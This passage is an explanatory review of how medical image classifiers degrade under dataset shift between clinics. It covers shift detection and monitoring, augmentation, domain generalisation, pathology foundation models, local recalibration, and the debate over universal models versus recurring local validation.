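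Several of these shifts accompanied worse performance. The AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12 after the changes in blood tests. For the move from community to academic hospitals, the AUC fell by 0.05 among patients aged 65 or over but rose by 0.07 among younger ones. Another measure of performance, the area under the precision-recall curve, fell for both age groups.

The choice of time window can affect whether a shift is detected. Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier data revealed no shift, but using two-week windows revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave. A long window averages out a brief change, while a short one may contain too few patients to detect a small change.

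### Identifying the type of shift

An alarm is more useful if it distinguishes a change in prevalence from a change in the images, because the log-odds formula can correct only the first. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues tried to distinguish the two changes without diagnoses, using public collections of chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs.

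They found that no single test was good at detecting both changes in prevalence and changes in patients or scanners. Tests on the classifier's scores were best at detecting changes in prevalence, but detected fewer than 5% of changes in the share of women among chest X-ray patients. Tests on image features detected most changes in patients and scanners but, on average, fewer than half of the changes in prevalence. The best features came from networks trained without diagnostic labels, even if the training images were ordinary photographs. A network trained to diagnose pneumonia tends to discard information that doesn't help with that diagnosis, which may include signs of a new scanner.

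Their method combines the two tests as follows:

1. Compare the old and new images by their features and by the classifier's scores. Stop if neither test finds a difference.
2. Estimate the new prevalence from the scores, and resample the old images to match it.
3. Compare the features again. If the difference has disappeared, the cause is a change in prevalence.
4. If the features still differ, the images themselves have changed. Compare the scores again to see whether adjusting the prevalence removed a difference there. If it did, both prevalence and images have changed. Otherwise only the images have.

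With 500 new images, the method correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts and an average of 89% of scanner shifts. With 1,000 images, it identified 85% of mixed shifts. These are good results for a method that uses no diagnoses, but the researchers created the shifts by resampling existing collections. Step 2 also relies on a prevalence estimate, which a new scanner can distort.

When images change, the method cannot distinguish a change in patients from a change in equipment, and it has no category for a change in diagnostic criteria. At clinic B it would detect no shift. If prevalence had changed at the same time, it could detect a prevalence shift, and the clinic might conclude that the log-odds correction was enough.

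### Flagging single unfamiliar images

The tests described so far compare whole sets of images, but a doctor also needs to know whether to trust the classifier's answer for one patient. Detectors of unfamiliar images check whether a single image would be very unlikely in the training data. Koch and colleagues point out that these detectors cannot replace the tests on sets. If a clinic treats only women, for example, each photograph looks ordinary and only the mix of patients is unusual.

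*Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy and Ren, 2022) describes an early medical example, Google's work on skin conditions. Rare conditions made up about 20% of cases in an earlier study, although each was too uncommon for a classifier to learn well. The researchers therefore trained a network on 26 common conditions and 68 rare ones, and tested whether it could recognise photographs of 65 other rare conditions as unfamiliar. The warning score was the total probability the network gave to the 68 rare training conditions. Training also rewarded the network for distinguishing the rare conditions, as a group, from the common ones.

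The warning score had an AUC of 0.794, compared with 0.756 for a network that put all rare conditions into one "reject" class. If one photograph of an unseen condition and one of a familiar condition were picked at random, the unseen one would have the higher warning score about 79% of the time. The score is useful but far from reliable, and a threshold that flagged most unseen conditions would also reject many familiar ones.

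Roy and Ren weigh these errors with a simple penalty. A wrong answer is penalized 1, refusing to answer for a familiar condition 0.5, and refusing for an unfamiliar one 0. Suppose a condition has a 20% chance of being unfamiliar, and the classifier is right 70% of the time when it is familiar. The expected penalty is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44 for answering and 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 for refusing, so refusing is slightly better. If the chance of an unfamiliar condition were 10%, answering would be better, at 0.37 against 0.45. These penalties are only illustrative, and missing a melanoma should presumably be penalized more than misdiagnosing a rash.

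More recent work tracks such warnings over time. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) cites a radiology study that looked for unfamiliar images with statistical process control, a set of methods for telling a real change from ordinary variation. One of these methods is the control chart, which, according to *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, plots a statistic over time and raises an alarm when it leaves its normal range. Suppose a detector normally flags 2% of images and a clinic takes 500 a week. It should flag about 10 a week, with a standard deviation of about 3, so a limit set three standard deviations above the average would be about 19. A week with 25 flagged images would be worth investigating. Lowering the limit would detect problems sooner but raise more false alarms. The tests on sets involve the same trade-off. A clinic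 that runs one every week at the usual 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A well-calibrated classifier's scores are enough to estimate its accuracy. Suppose it gives 60 patients a 5% probability of disease and 40 patients an 80% probability, and it calls everyone above 50% positive. About 57 of the 60 negative calls and 32 of the 40 positive calls should be correct, so its expected accuracy is 89%. About 35 patients should have the disease, including 3 with negative calls, so its expected sensitivity is 32/35, or 91%.

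The estimate is reliable only if the model is well calibrated. If only 24 of the 40 patients with a positive call have the disease at the new clinic, the true accuracy is 81%, but the estimate remains 89% because the scores are the same. One of Young and colleagues' melanoma models was overconfident in the same way. At clinic B, the estimated sensitivity would stay near 90% after the true sensitivity had fallen to 55%. A change in prevalence alone also makes the estimate inaccurate, unless the clinic corrects the probabilities first.

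*Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) proposes making these estimates more reliable by accounting for an image's distance from the training data, because a classifier can be very confident about an image unlike any it was trained on. This may help with unusual images, but not when the diagnostic criterion changes and all the images still resemble the training data.

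Developers can also predict the effect of a known change before it happens, using a generative model to show how their labelled images might have looked from another scanner. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) did this for chest X-rays, also simulating changes in patients' characteristics, and compared the simulated changes in performance with real ones. The correlation was 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best ordinary image alteration, a change in sharpness. Agreement on the ranking was weaker, with a Kendall's τ of 0.49, which means the simulation put about three-quarters of pairs in the right order if there were no ties. A few large scanner effects could therefore explain much of the high correlation. Changes in patients had smaller effects, which were harder to predict.

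### Which alarms predict harm

Badea and colleagues tested directly whether an alarm implies worse performance. They began with a real version of the border at clinic A, using chest X-ray classifiers whose last layer calculates each score as a weighted sum of 1,024 features. Some combinations of feature changes leave such a sum unchanged. For example, if a score is 2a − b, raising a by 1 and b by 2 has no effect on it. The researchers changed the features only in ways that cancelled out for every score. An MMD test on the features raised an alarm in all six trials, while an MMD test on the scores never did. The classifiers' performance did not change, apart from rounding errors.

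They then altered 2,000 X-rays in 30 ways, using ten types of alteration, such as blur or noise, at three strengths each. The feature test raised an alarm for 97% of the combinations of classifier and alteration, and the score test for 52%. To find out which signals predicted harm, they fitted the relation between signal and harm using one classifier and nine types of alteration, then used it to predict the harm to the other classifier from the tenth type. They measured harm mainly by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual label (1 or 0). In the table, lower figures are better, and 1 is the error from always guessing the average harm.

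| Signal | Error for Brier score | Error for loss of AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average probability | 0.46 | 1.63 |
| MMD on probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| MMD on image features | 1.11 | 0.57 |

The change in average probability was the best predictor of harm to the Brier score but was worse than guessing for the AUC. This makes sense because raising every patient's score can ruin calibration without changing how the patients are ranked. The feature test almost always raised an alarm. It was the best predictor of harm to the AUC but was no better than guessing for the Brier score. A clinic should therefore decide which harm it most wants to detect before choosing a monitor.

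The evidence is limited because the alterations were artificial, the researchers added the AUC comparison after the main analysis, and both classifiers had AUCs below the researchers' preset minimum of 0.75. But two other networks with AUCs of about 0.77 gave the same result in the cancelling-out experiment, so that finding does not seem to depend on weak classifiers.

Badea and colleagues recommend that staff check the scanner settings and where the images come from if only the features have changed. They say that changes in the scores can justify a closer review by doctors, but that measuring actual performance requires confirmed diagnoses. Kore and colleagues similarly suggest using alarms to decide when to pay for new labels.

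An alarm can also show that existing checks are out of date. Suppose a classifier is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and a hospital labels the cases of 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once its patient mix. The error rate in this sample is 9.2%. If nine in ten patients are now women, the true rate is 18.8%, but the monthly sample will still give 9.2% until the hospital updates the proportions of men and women in it.

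## Ways to make a classifier hold up in new clinics

If monitoring reveals a problem, a clinic can adjust the classifier locally. Developers can try to prevent such problems before release by randomly altering the training images, collecting data from more hospitals, changing the training objective, or starting from a foundation model. Each method helps with only some kinds of shift.

### Altering the training images

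Augmentation changes each training image at random, for example by rotating or brightening it, and keeps the label. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes this as removing features. Suppose the slides with cancer at the training hospital are darker than the others. A network could use darkness to predict cancer, but random changes in brightness make darkness a poor predictor, so training favours other features. Augmentation therefore mainly addresses acquisition shift.

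*Augment like there's no tomorrow* tests an extreme form of this approach, called StrongAugment. It applies two to five alterations to each image, drawn from a long list that includes colour, contrast, blur and rotation. Their strength is also random, within the widest range that seemed possible. The paper compares StrongAugment with two general methods, RandAugment and TrivialAugment, and with RandAugment-HE, a version adapted to haematoxylin and eosin, the usual tissue stains. The researchers trained five networks with each method to recognise prostate cancer on slides from 30 patients in Helsinki.

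All four methods gave similar AUCs on unaltered slides from a Dutch hospital. When the researchers altered those slides, StrongAugment's AUC was up to 50 percentage points higher than those of the other methods, some of which did no better than chance. When they doubled the brightness, its AUC was 0.461 higher than TrivialAugment's, even though TrivialAugment had varied brightness over a slightly wider range during training. Young and colleagues' melanoma models were also inconsistent under alterations used in their training. The Finnish group suspects that StrongAugment did better because it applies many alterations to the same image, but they did not test this separately.

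The gain of 50 points comes from artificially altered images, and the classifier trained with StrongAugment had already seen most of the types of alteration in the test. It also held up under noise and JPEG compression, which were not in its training. The differences on real slides were smaller. On the group's 72 differently stained and scanned slide images, StrongAugment's AUC was at least 0.03 higher than RandAugment's on 24 images, TrivialAugment's on 28 and RandAugment-HE's on 10. It was at least 0.03 lower on only one. A developer who already varies the stain colours can therefore expect a smaller improvement.

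A classifier can do well in external validation on several datasets and still do poorly at another hospital. Networks trained in Helsinki with RandAugment or RandAugment-HE did about as well as those trained with StrongAugment on three datasets from Sweden and the Netherlands, but their AUC was only 0.6 to 0.7 on a dataset from Vancouver.

Strong augmentation can also remove useful information. *Developing Robust AI Applications for Clinical Use*, a pathology overview, notes that colour and shape are important diagnostic signs, so altering them too much can make a model worse. An earlier comparison cited by the Finnish group found slightly better results at outside hospitals with light augmentation than with strong augmentation.

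Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on images altered in the way most likely to cause a mistake, seems less useful for new hospitals. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, tested two versions on four collections of non-medical images. Both versions lowered accuracy on unaltered images from unseen sources in every collection. In a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, accuracy fell from 80.2% to 75.3% with one version and 72.3% with the other. Resistance to attacks carried over to unseen sources, including in a medical test, so the method may still suit a developer worried about tampering.

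### Training on more hospitals

Data from additional hospitals can cover differences that a developer would not think to simulate. Adding patients from new hospitals also usually helps more than adding the same number from one hospital, because each hospital gives only one observation about hospitals in general, however many patients it contributes. Suppose the ideal weight for a lung shadow varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the developer wants the average weight. Estimating the weight from 1,000 patients at one hospital adds a standard error of 0.1, and more patients from that hospital would reduce only this added error.

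| Training data | Typical error in the weight |
|---|---|
| 1,000 patients from one hospital | √(0.3² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.32 |
| 10,000 patients from one hospital | √(0.3² + 0.1²/10) ≈ 0.30 |
| 100 patients from each of ten hospitals | √((0.3² + 10 × 0.1²)/10) ≈ 0.14 |

Increasing the number of patients from 1,000 to 10,000 at one hospital barely reduces the error, because most of the error comes from the choice of hospital. Drawing 1,000 patients from ten hospitals instead cuts the error by more than half. The benefit could be much smaller in practice, because a real network has millions of weights and the ten hospitals may all be alike.

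Some of the clearest experiments on varied training data concern image reconstruction, not diagnosis. Lin and Heckel (2024), in *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, studied networks that produce an MRI image from a quarter of the usual measurements, which shortens the scan. They trained networks on 13 datasets totaling 413,000 image slices and tested them on four others that differed in scanner maker, body part or type of scan. These networks produced better images on the unseen datasets than networks trained only on the largest collection of brain or knee scans, and matched those networks on that collection.

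In a separate experiment, Lin and Heckel found that one network trained on two kinds of scan matched two specialised networks, even with half the combined training images. They attribute the benefit of varied training data to its greater chance of containing an image that resembles a given test image. In their data, this similarity correlated strongly with performance. But networks trained on varied data often still performed worse than a network trained on the new kind of scan itself.

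They also observed what they call distributional overfitting. In one experiment, a network trained on brain scans improved on both brain and knee scans for about 15 passes through the data, then kept improving slightly on brains but got worse on knees. A developer who watches only the validation loss from the training hospitals would miss this and train for too long. If the same thing happens in diagnosis, holding out one hospital to decide when to stop would reveal it.

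A classifier can learn to guess the disease label from the hospital's identity. Image reconstruction avoids this problem because the correct output is the full image, not a disease label. When Zech and colleagues pooled X-rays from two hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia, the hospital became a shortcut. A developer can reduce this risk by sampling or weighting the cases so that the disease is equally common at every training hospital. The resulting probabilities then need to be corrected for prevalence before use. Balancing the hospitals does not remove shortcuts within them, such as a scanner that staff use mainly for very ill patients, or reconcile labels that mean different things at different hospitals. Adding data can also do harm without such shortcuts. Lin and Heckel cite work on models of images and text in which combining sources indiscriminately produced less robust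 models than using the best single source.

Pathologists can add variety with less work by scanning the same glass slide again on another machine. *Developing Robust AI Applications for Clinical Use* recommends this because software can align the two images and copy the annotations across, so nobody has to label the tissue twice. However, the new scan may be less sharp, and a feature that a pathologist marked on the first image may no longer be visible. Rescanning adds no new patients, so it helps only with acquisition shift.

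### Penalising differences between training hospitals

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all training images, whichever hospital they come from. Domain generalisation methods instead use the fact that the images come from several hospitals, in the hope that patterns found at all of them will also hold at a new one.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) concentrates on the hospital where the model does worst:

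minimise over f: max(R₁(f), R₂(f), …, R_K(f))

Here R_k(f) is the average loss of model f at hospital k. Suppose one model has losses of 0.20 and 0.60 at two hospitals of equal size, and another has 0.40 and 0.45. Ordinary training selects the first model because its average loss is lower (0.40 against 0.425). Group DRO selects the second because its worst loss is lower (0.45 against 0.60). This limits the loss at the worst training hospital, but a new hospital may be worse in some other way.

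Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features that mean the same thing everywhere. It divides the model into a part φ that extracts features and a final classifier w, and requires a single w to be the best possible classifier for those features at every training hospital. Since that requirement is hard to impose exactly, the usual version adds a penalty:

minimise over f: Σ_k [ R_k(f) + λ · (dR_k(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

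In this version, f is the model's log-odds and w is a single number that multiplies them. If slightly more extreme or more cautious scores would lower the loss at hospital k, the derivative is not zero and the penalty applies. The constant λ scales the penalty.

In the earlier example of the shadow and the metal tag, suppose half the patients at each of two hospitals have pneumonia, and the shadow always multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 4. The tag multiplies the odds by 4 at one hospital and by 1.5 at the other. A model that uses only the shadow incurs no penalty, but one that gives the tag an intermediate weight incurs a penalty at both hospitals, because its predictions are too cautious at the first and too extreme at the second.

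IRM can go wrong if prevalence differs between hospitals. If only 10% of patients at the second hospital have pneumonia, a shadow there means a 31% risk instead of 80%. Then no single classifier based on the shadow is best at both hospitals, so IRM penalises a genuine sign of disease. Balancing the prevalence beforehand avoids this, as it does for ordinary pooled training.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested how much such methods help in practice. They trained 45,900 networks using ordinary training and eight alternatives on seven image collections, always leaving one source out for testing. None of the collections was medical; they included handwritten digits, drawings and photographs from wildlife cameras. They also compared three ways of choosing each method's settings, such as λ. The table gives average accuracy on the unseen sources.

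| Settings chosen on | Ordinary training | IRM | Group DRO | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training sources | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% |
| A training source left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 63.9% |
| Images from the test source | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 69.1% |

CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the features across sources, scored highest in the first row, but by only 0.2 points. No method beat the average for ordinary training by more than one point, however the settings were chosen. Ordinary training also outperformed the best previously published results on four standard collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, and acknowledge that other methods might improve with the same care. Their finding is mostly about fair comparison, because a new method can look good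 when its inventors tune it more carefully than the methods they compare it with.

How the settings were chosen mattered most on a set of coloured digits, where the relation between colour and label changes between sources. When the researchers chose the settings on images from the test source, IRM reached 70.2% accuracy and ordinary training 58.5%. When they chose them on the training sources, both reached about 52%. IRM could therefore exploit the stable feature, but only when its settings were chosen on images from the source it was supposed to generalise to. A developer preparing a classifier for unknown clinics doesn't have images from those clinics.

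Later work mostly agrees. *EMGBench* (2024) tested IRM and CORAL on electrical recordings from muscles and found that they performed about as well as ordinary training. It notes that Koh and colleagues had similar results on their benchmark. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes IRM as generalising poorly both in theory and in experiments. However, *Semantic Data Augmentation Enhanced Invariant Risk Minimization for Medical Image Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that IRM and a related method clearly beat ordinary training at diagnosing eye disease. That paper proposes an improved form of IRM, and its comparison is the kind that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn about. Ordinary training on varied data remains the sensible default unless an independent group confirms the result after tuning each method equally carefully.

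The larger change since 2020 is in the networks that developers start from. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* raises the question of how much of the gap between hospitals closes just by starting from a pathology foundation model, and how much still needs a special training objective. It treats the two as complementary, since a developer can apply such an objective on top of any foundation model.

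### Whether foundation models close the gap

A foundation model learns from images made by many laboratories, so one might expect it to ignore differences in staining and scanning. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested this for ten pathology models with 2,000 patches of tissue. The patches came from five medical centres and five types of cancer. For each patch, the researchers found the 50 others with the most similar features, and calculated a robustness index:

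R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

If an average patch has 30 neighbours with the same cancer type and 25 from the same centre, the index is 1.2. Virchow2 scored 1.2, and the other nine models scored below 1, including UNI2-h at 0.93 and Phikon-v2 at 0.74. A simple classifier on Phikon-v2's features identified the medical centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83.0%.

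A useless model can score well on the index, just as the random-score program was robust but useless. By design, two patches picked at random from the dataset are as likely to share a cancer type as they are to share a centre. Features containing no information would therefore score about 1, better than nine of the ten models. De Jong and colleagues recommend judging a model on predictive performance as well as robustness for this reason.

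They also checked whether the centre contributed to mistakes. Their classifier gave each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours, so they could see which neighbours had led to a wrong answer. If the centre were irrelevant, about 20% of those neighbours would come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did, so the classifier was in effect matching patches by laboratory.

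*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) extended this work into a public benchmark, PathoROB, with a revised index on which 1 means full robustness. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises the results for 20 models, whose scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. Models with more training data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.692). Standardising the stain colours and then correcting the features for each centre did not eliminate the drops in performance between centres. A figure from the study, reproduced in HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*, shows that with every model, it was possible to identify which centre most patches came from.

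A model can encode which hospital an image came from without making diagnoses worse, because the small classifier on top may ignore that information. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) gives Phikon an index of only 0.011 on tumour patches from five Dutch hospitals, which means that its features are grouped almost entirely by hospital. Yet Zheng and colleagues' best classifier used Phikon's features and still transferred well to one of those hospitals. The risk that a classifier will rely on hospital information is greatest if disease is more common at some training hospitals than others.

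Filiot and colleagues, most of whom work for the pathology company Waiv, tried to remove this information by training ten foundation models further. The average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Average index before | Average index after | Dutch hospitals before | Dutch hospitals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.799 | 0.935 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 | 0.544 | 0.901 |
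| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 0.019 | 0.702 |
| Phikon | 0.476 | 0.630 | 0.011 | 0.244 |

None of the Dutch hospitals had supplied images for the additional training, so the improvement carried over to unfamiliar laboratories. Before the training, the main groups in Phikon-v2's features matched the hospitals and had no relation to whether a patch contained tumour. After it, the groups matched whether a patch contained tumour, with almost no relation to the hospital.

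The effect on diagnosis is smaller. The paper reports a 43% improvement in performance across three other benchmarks, but that figure is based on the models' rankings. On the benchmark of whole-slide tasks, the average score rose from 54.9 to 56.6. Simple classifiers trained on patches became slightly less accurate for some models, including UNI2-h, where accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.5%. More robust features are promising, but a hospital would still want to know the classifier's sensitivity and specificity on its own task.

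Other groups report encouraging results with less work. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) added a small set of trainable parameters to a foundation model and trained them with strong augmentation, which left fewer traces of the source dataset in the features. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* deliberately varied stains and scanners to test seven models on sarcomas, rare tumours of soft tissue. UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN were fairly robust, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. Large-scale pretraining therefore seems to work well with targeted variation in the training data.

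There is less evidence for general multimodal models, which process both images and text. CLIP did worst of the eight models in Koyun's transfers, so training on a wide range of ordinary pictures did not make up for a lack of training on tissue. But Kömen and colleagues found that aligning pathology images with text reduced, but did not eliminate, the risk of errors caused by the medical centre. The review *Artificial intelligence and anti-cancer drugs* notes that the evidence for foundation and multimodal models in pathology is still mainly retrospective, and calls for controlled studies across institutions.

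### Adapting the classifier at the new clinic

The methods above have to work for clinics the developer knows nothing about. Once a clinic has installed the classifier, the clinic's own data can be used to adjust it.

| Adjustment | What the clinic needs | Main assumption | Can it raise the AUC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence correction | The local rate of disease | Diseased and healthy patients look as they did in training | No |
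| New threshold | Confirmed diagnoses | Future patients resemble those with diagnoses | No |
| Recalibration | Confirmed diagnoses | A simple curve links the old scores to the true risks | No |
| Score alignment | Images without diagnoses | Only the equipment has changed | No |
| Image or feature correction | Images from the new equipment | The correction leaves signs of disease intact | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | More confirmed diagnoses | The cases are numerous and typical enough to learn from | Yes |

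Choosing a new threshold is the simplest adjustment, but it takes many confirmed diagnoses. Suppose a clinic wants a sensitivity of 90% and picks the threshold that catches 90% of its confirmed cases. With 20 such cases, the true sensitivity could easily be 13 percentage points higher or lower, although the normal approximation behind this figure is rough for so few cases. With 100 cases, the margin is about 6 points. In a screening programme where 2% of patients have the disease, finding 100 cases means following up about 5,000 people.

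Recalibration adjusts the probabilities as well. A common version fits two numbers, a and b, to the local cases:

logit p_new = a + b · logit p_old

The number a raises or lowers every risk, and b corrects overconfidence or excessive caution. If a is 0 and b is 0.5, an estimated risk of 90% becomes 75% and a risk of 10% becomes 25%. The prevalence correction is the special case in which b is 1 and a depends only on the two disease rates. Recalibration doesn't change the AUC as long as b is positive.

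#### Aligning the scores without diagnoses

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, developed a method that needs no confirmed diagnoses. It compares the scores from a new scanner with a reference set of scores from a familiar one, and replaces each new score with the reference score of the same rank:

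s_aligned = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(s))

F_new(s) is the share of new scores at or below s, and F_ref⁻¹ gives the reference score with the same share at or below it. For example, if the 95th percentile of scores is 0.40 on the new scanner and was 0.70 on the old one, the method changes 0.40 to 0.70. The old threshold can then stay in place.

The researchers trained a breast cancer classifier and chose the threshold at which its sensitivity equalled its specificity on 3,221 screening cases from a Hologic scanner. They then applied the classifier to cases from three other makes of scanner. The table gives Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

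| Scanner | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto, Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens, UK | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE Healthcare, UK | 0.644 | 0.640 |

On the Giotto scanner, the old threshold was close to useless, and alignment restored sensitivity and specificity to roughly 83% each. On the other two scanners, alignment brought sensitivity and specificity back into balance but hardly changed Youden's index, because each gain in one came with a similar loss in the other. The same happened with tissue patches from the two unseen hospitals in Camelyon17-WILDS. A clinic may still value the restored balance, because otherwise it could be using a threshold with lower sensitivity and fewer false alarms than it agreed to, without noticing.

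About 250 new cases were enough for good results on the mammograms, and the researchers estimate that many screening sites would collect 500 within days. In simulations where a new scanner gradually replaced an old one, aligning each scanner separately, using its images from the previous two weeks, kept sensitivity and specificity balanced throughout.

The method relies on the disease being about as common on the new scanner as in the reference set. If it is much more common, alignment can make the classifier miss many ill patients. For example, the earlier classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 flags 116 of every 1,000 people in a screening programme where 2% have the disease. If a hospital clinic aligns its scores to that programme, the classifier will flag about 116 of every 1,000 patients there too, because alignment makes the two sets of scores match. But 200 of every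 1,000 patients at the clinic are ill, so even if every flagged patient had the disease, the sensitivity would be only 58%, compared with 90% without alignment.

Roschewitz and colleagues suggest resampling the reference set to match the new clinic's prevalence, if known. They advise against automatic alignment when the cause of the shift is unclear, and suggest waiting a few days before applying it so that staff can check for other causes. The method also requires that the change of scanner didn't lower the AUC, which a clinic can't verify without diagnoses. It therefore best suits a screening programme that replaces a scanner while its patients stay the same.

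#### Correcting images and retraining the network

If a new scanner makes images harder to classify, the clinic has to change the images, their features or the network. *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* (2025) trained a small network to adjust the tones of mammograms from another manufacturer so that an existing breast density classifier could classify them. As the correcting network became more powerful, performance on the validation images rose above what the classifier achieved on its original scanner, but performance on the test images fell. The training images lacked two of the four density classes, and the network had apparently learned to make images easier to classify for the remaining two, beyond correcting for the scanner.

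*One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) uses control regions from the same slide to predict how a scanner has shifted a foundation model's features, then corrects them. This brought the features of matching tissue from different scanners 16% to 39% closer together. Simpler corrections, such as one based on each scanner's average, sometimes did about as well. Closer features should make a classifier's answers more consistent, but the distances do not measure how many diagnoses would change.

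Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled cases from the new clinic. It can address almost any kind of shift, including a new definition of the disease, because the new labels follow the local definition. A small amount of data can help a lot if it contains variation missing from the original training set, as Koh and colleagues found when they added a single slide from an unseen hospital.

Fine-tuning is flexible enough that overfitting is likely with only a few hundred X-rays, so developers often retrain only the last layers. They also need separate local cases to test the result, which leaves fewer for training. The network can also learn the new clinic's shortcuts, which a local test would not reveal. Fine-tuning can cause a problem similar to Lin and Heckel's distributional overfitting. They cite earlier work in which prolonged fine-tuning of CLIP reduced its performance on other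 kinds of data. A hospital group that fine-tunes a classifier at one site should therefore test it again before using the new version at the others.

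## One model for all clinics or a check at each clinic

Some researchers think strong robustness is the wrong goal for much of medicine. They want each hospital to test a model on its own patients and retrain it if necessary. The opposing case is that a disease looks much the same everywhere, so a diagnostic model should work everywhere too, and that small clinics have too few patients to test a model properly.

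### The case for one model

A breast tumour in Thailand resembles one in Sweden, so a model that detects tumours in one country and misses them in the other has probably learned something other than what tumours look like. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, is a prominent critic of universal models, but even he says in Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022) that he will not believe a model based on biology is any good unless it generalises. An external test is therefore informative even for a hospital that never intends to share its model. Zech and colleagues' pooled pneumonia model performed much better in internal tests than in Indiana, partly because it could recognise which hospital an X-ray came from.

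Some imaging results support this position. Google's retinal software was at least as sensitive as specialists at nine Thai sites, and classifiers built on Virchow2's features still ranked tissue patches almost perfectly when moved between Dutch hospitals. Shah adds that a fair model has to work for every racial and ethnic group. A hospital that tunes a model to its usual patients may make it worse for the few who differ.

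A single model is also more practical. A rural clinic may have nobody who can retrain a network, and too few confirmed diagnoses to tell whether retraining helped. If 100 hospitals share one model, they all benefit when one of them discovers a fault, whereas if each runs its own version, the fault may or may not affect the other 99.

### The case for local checks

Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, imagine a hospital that builds a model to predict which patients will catch a contagious diarrhoeal infection on its wards. The model helps staff prevent outbreaks, so a rural partner hospital adopts it, but it performs badly there. The model had implicitly learned to predict infections under the first hospital's programme to limit antibiotic use, which the second hospital lacks. Futoma and colleagues see no reason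 for the first hospital to stop using the model. They require only that a model keep working on later patients at the place that uses it.

In tasks like this, the model partly predicts what the hospital will do. Many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop treatment, so a model that predicts death there largely predicts that decision, which depends on local custom and the patient's wishes. Shah makes the same point about predicting which patients will be readmitted. If such a model worked equally well in Palo Alto and Mumbai, he would suspect something was wrong with it.

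Futoma and colleagues also argue that the demand for universal rules often produces systems that are mediocre or poor at many sites instead of strong at one. They and Shah think this demand partly reflects incentives. Journals want results that interest many readers, and vendors earn more if they can sell the same model to every hospital. Shah would prefer hospitals to share "recipes" for training and evaluating a model and apply them to their own data.

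In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina, Shah and colleagues turn this position into a procedure called recurring local validation. A hospital first tests the model on its own past cases, then does a silent run on new patients and can use the data from that run to fine-tune the model. Once the model is in use, the hospital repeats the test at intervals. Youssef and colleagues point out that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, and that such datasets may not resemble the patients of any hospital that will buy the model. They also note that after criticism of the Epic sepsis program's performance at individual hospitals, its developer announced that it would tune the program to each hospital's patients.

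*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar view of clinical prediction in general, arguing that good results in one external test do not show that a model will work in the next clinic.

### How each side answers the other

A defender of universal models can reply that the infection model is fragile even at the hospital that built it, because it would probably fail there if the hospital ended its antibiotic programme. Futoma and colleagues accept that the hospital would then have to update the model. But a hospital usually knows when it changes its own policy, whereas a vendor selling to hundreds of hospitals cannot keep track of all their policies.

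The best reply to the argument from biology is that a classifier receives an image from a particular scanner, and someone has to choose a threshold for its scores. On the Giotto mammography scanner, the old threshold was almost useless until Roschewitz and colleagues aligned the scores, although the cancers were presumably much like those elsewhere. Even models that use no images can have this problem. In their earlier paper on calibration, Van Calster and colleagues compared two formulas for the risk of cardiovascular disease, and one overestimated the risk of British patients. Both are similar to Shah's example of a model that should work everywhere, a formula for the same risk that uses only physiological measurements.

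Futoma and colleagues concede that broad generalisation may be feasible in imaging, and give diabetic eye disease as an example. The case for one model is therefore strongest for tasks such as detecting tumour cells or retinal damage, where the disease causes what the image shows and clinics define the disease in the same way. Local models are easiest to justify for predicting readmission, infection on the ward or death in intensive care. A pneumonia classifier trained on radiologists' reports falls in between, because its labels depend on local reporting habits as well as on the patient's disease.

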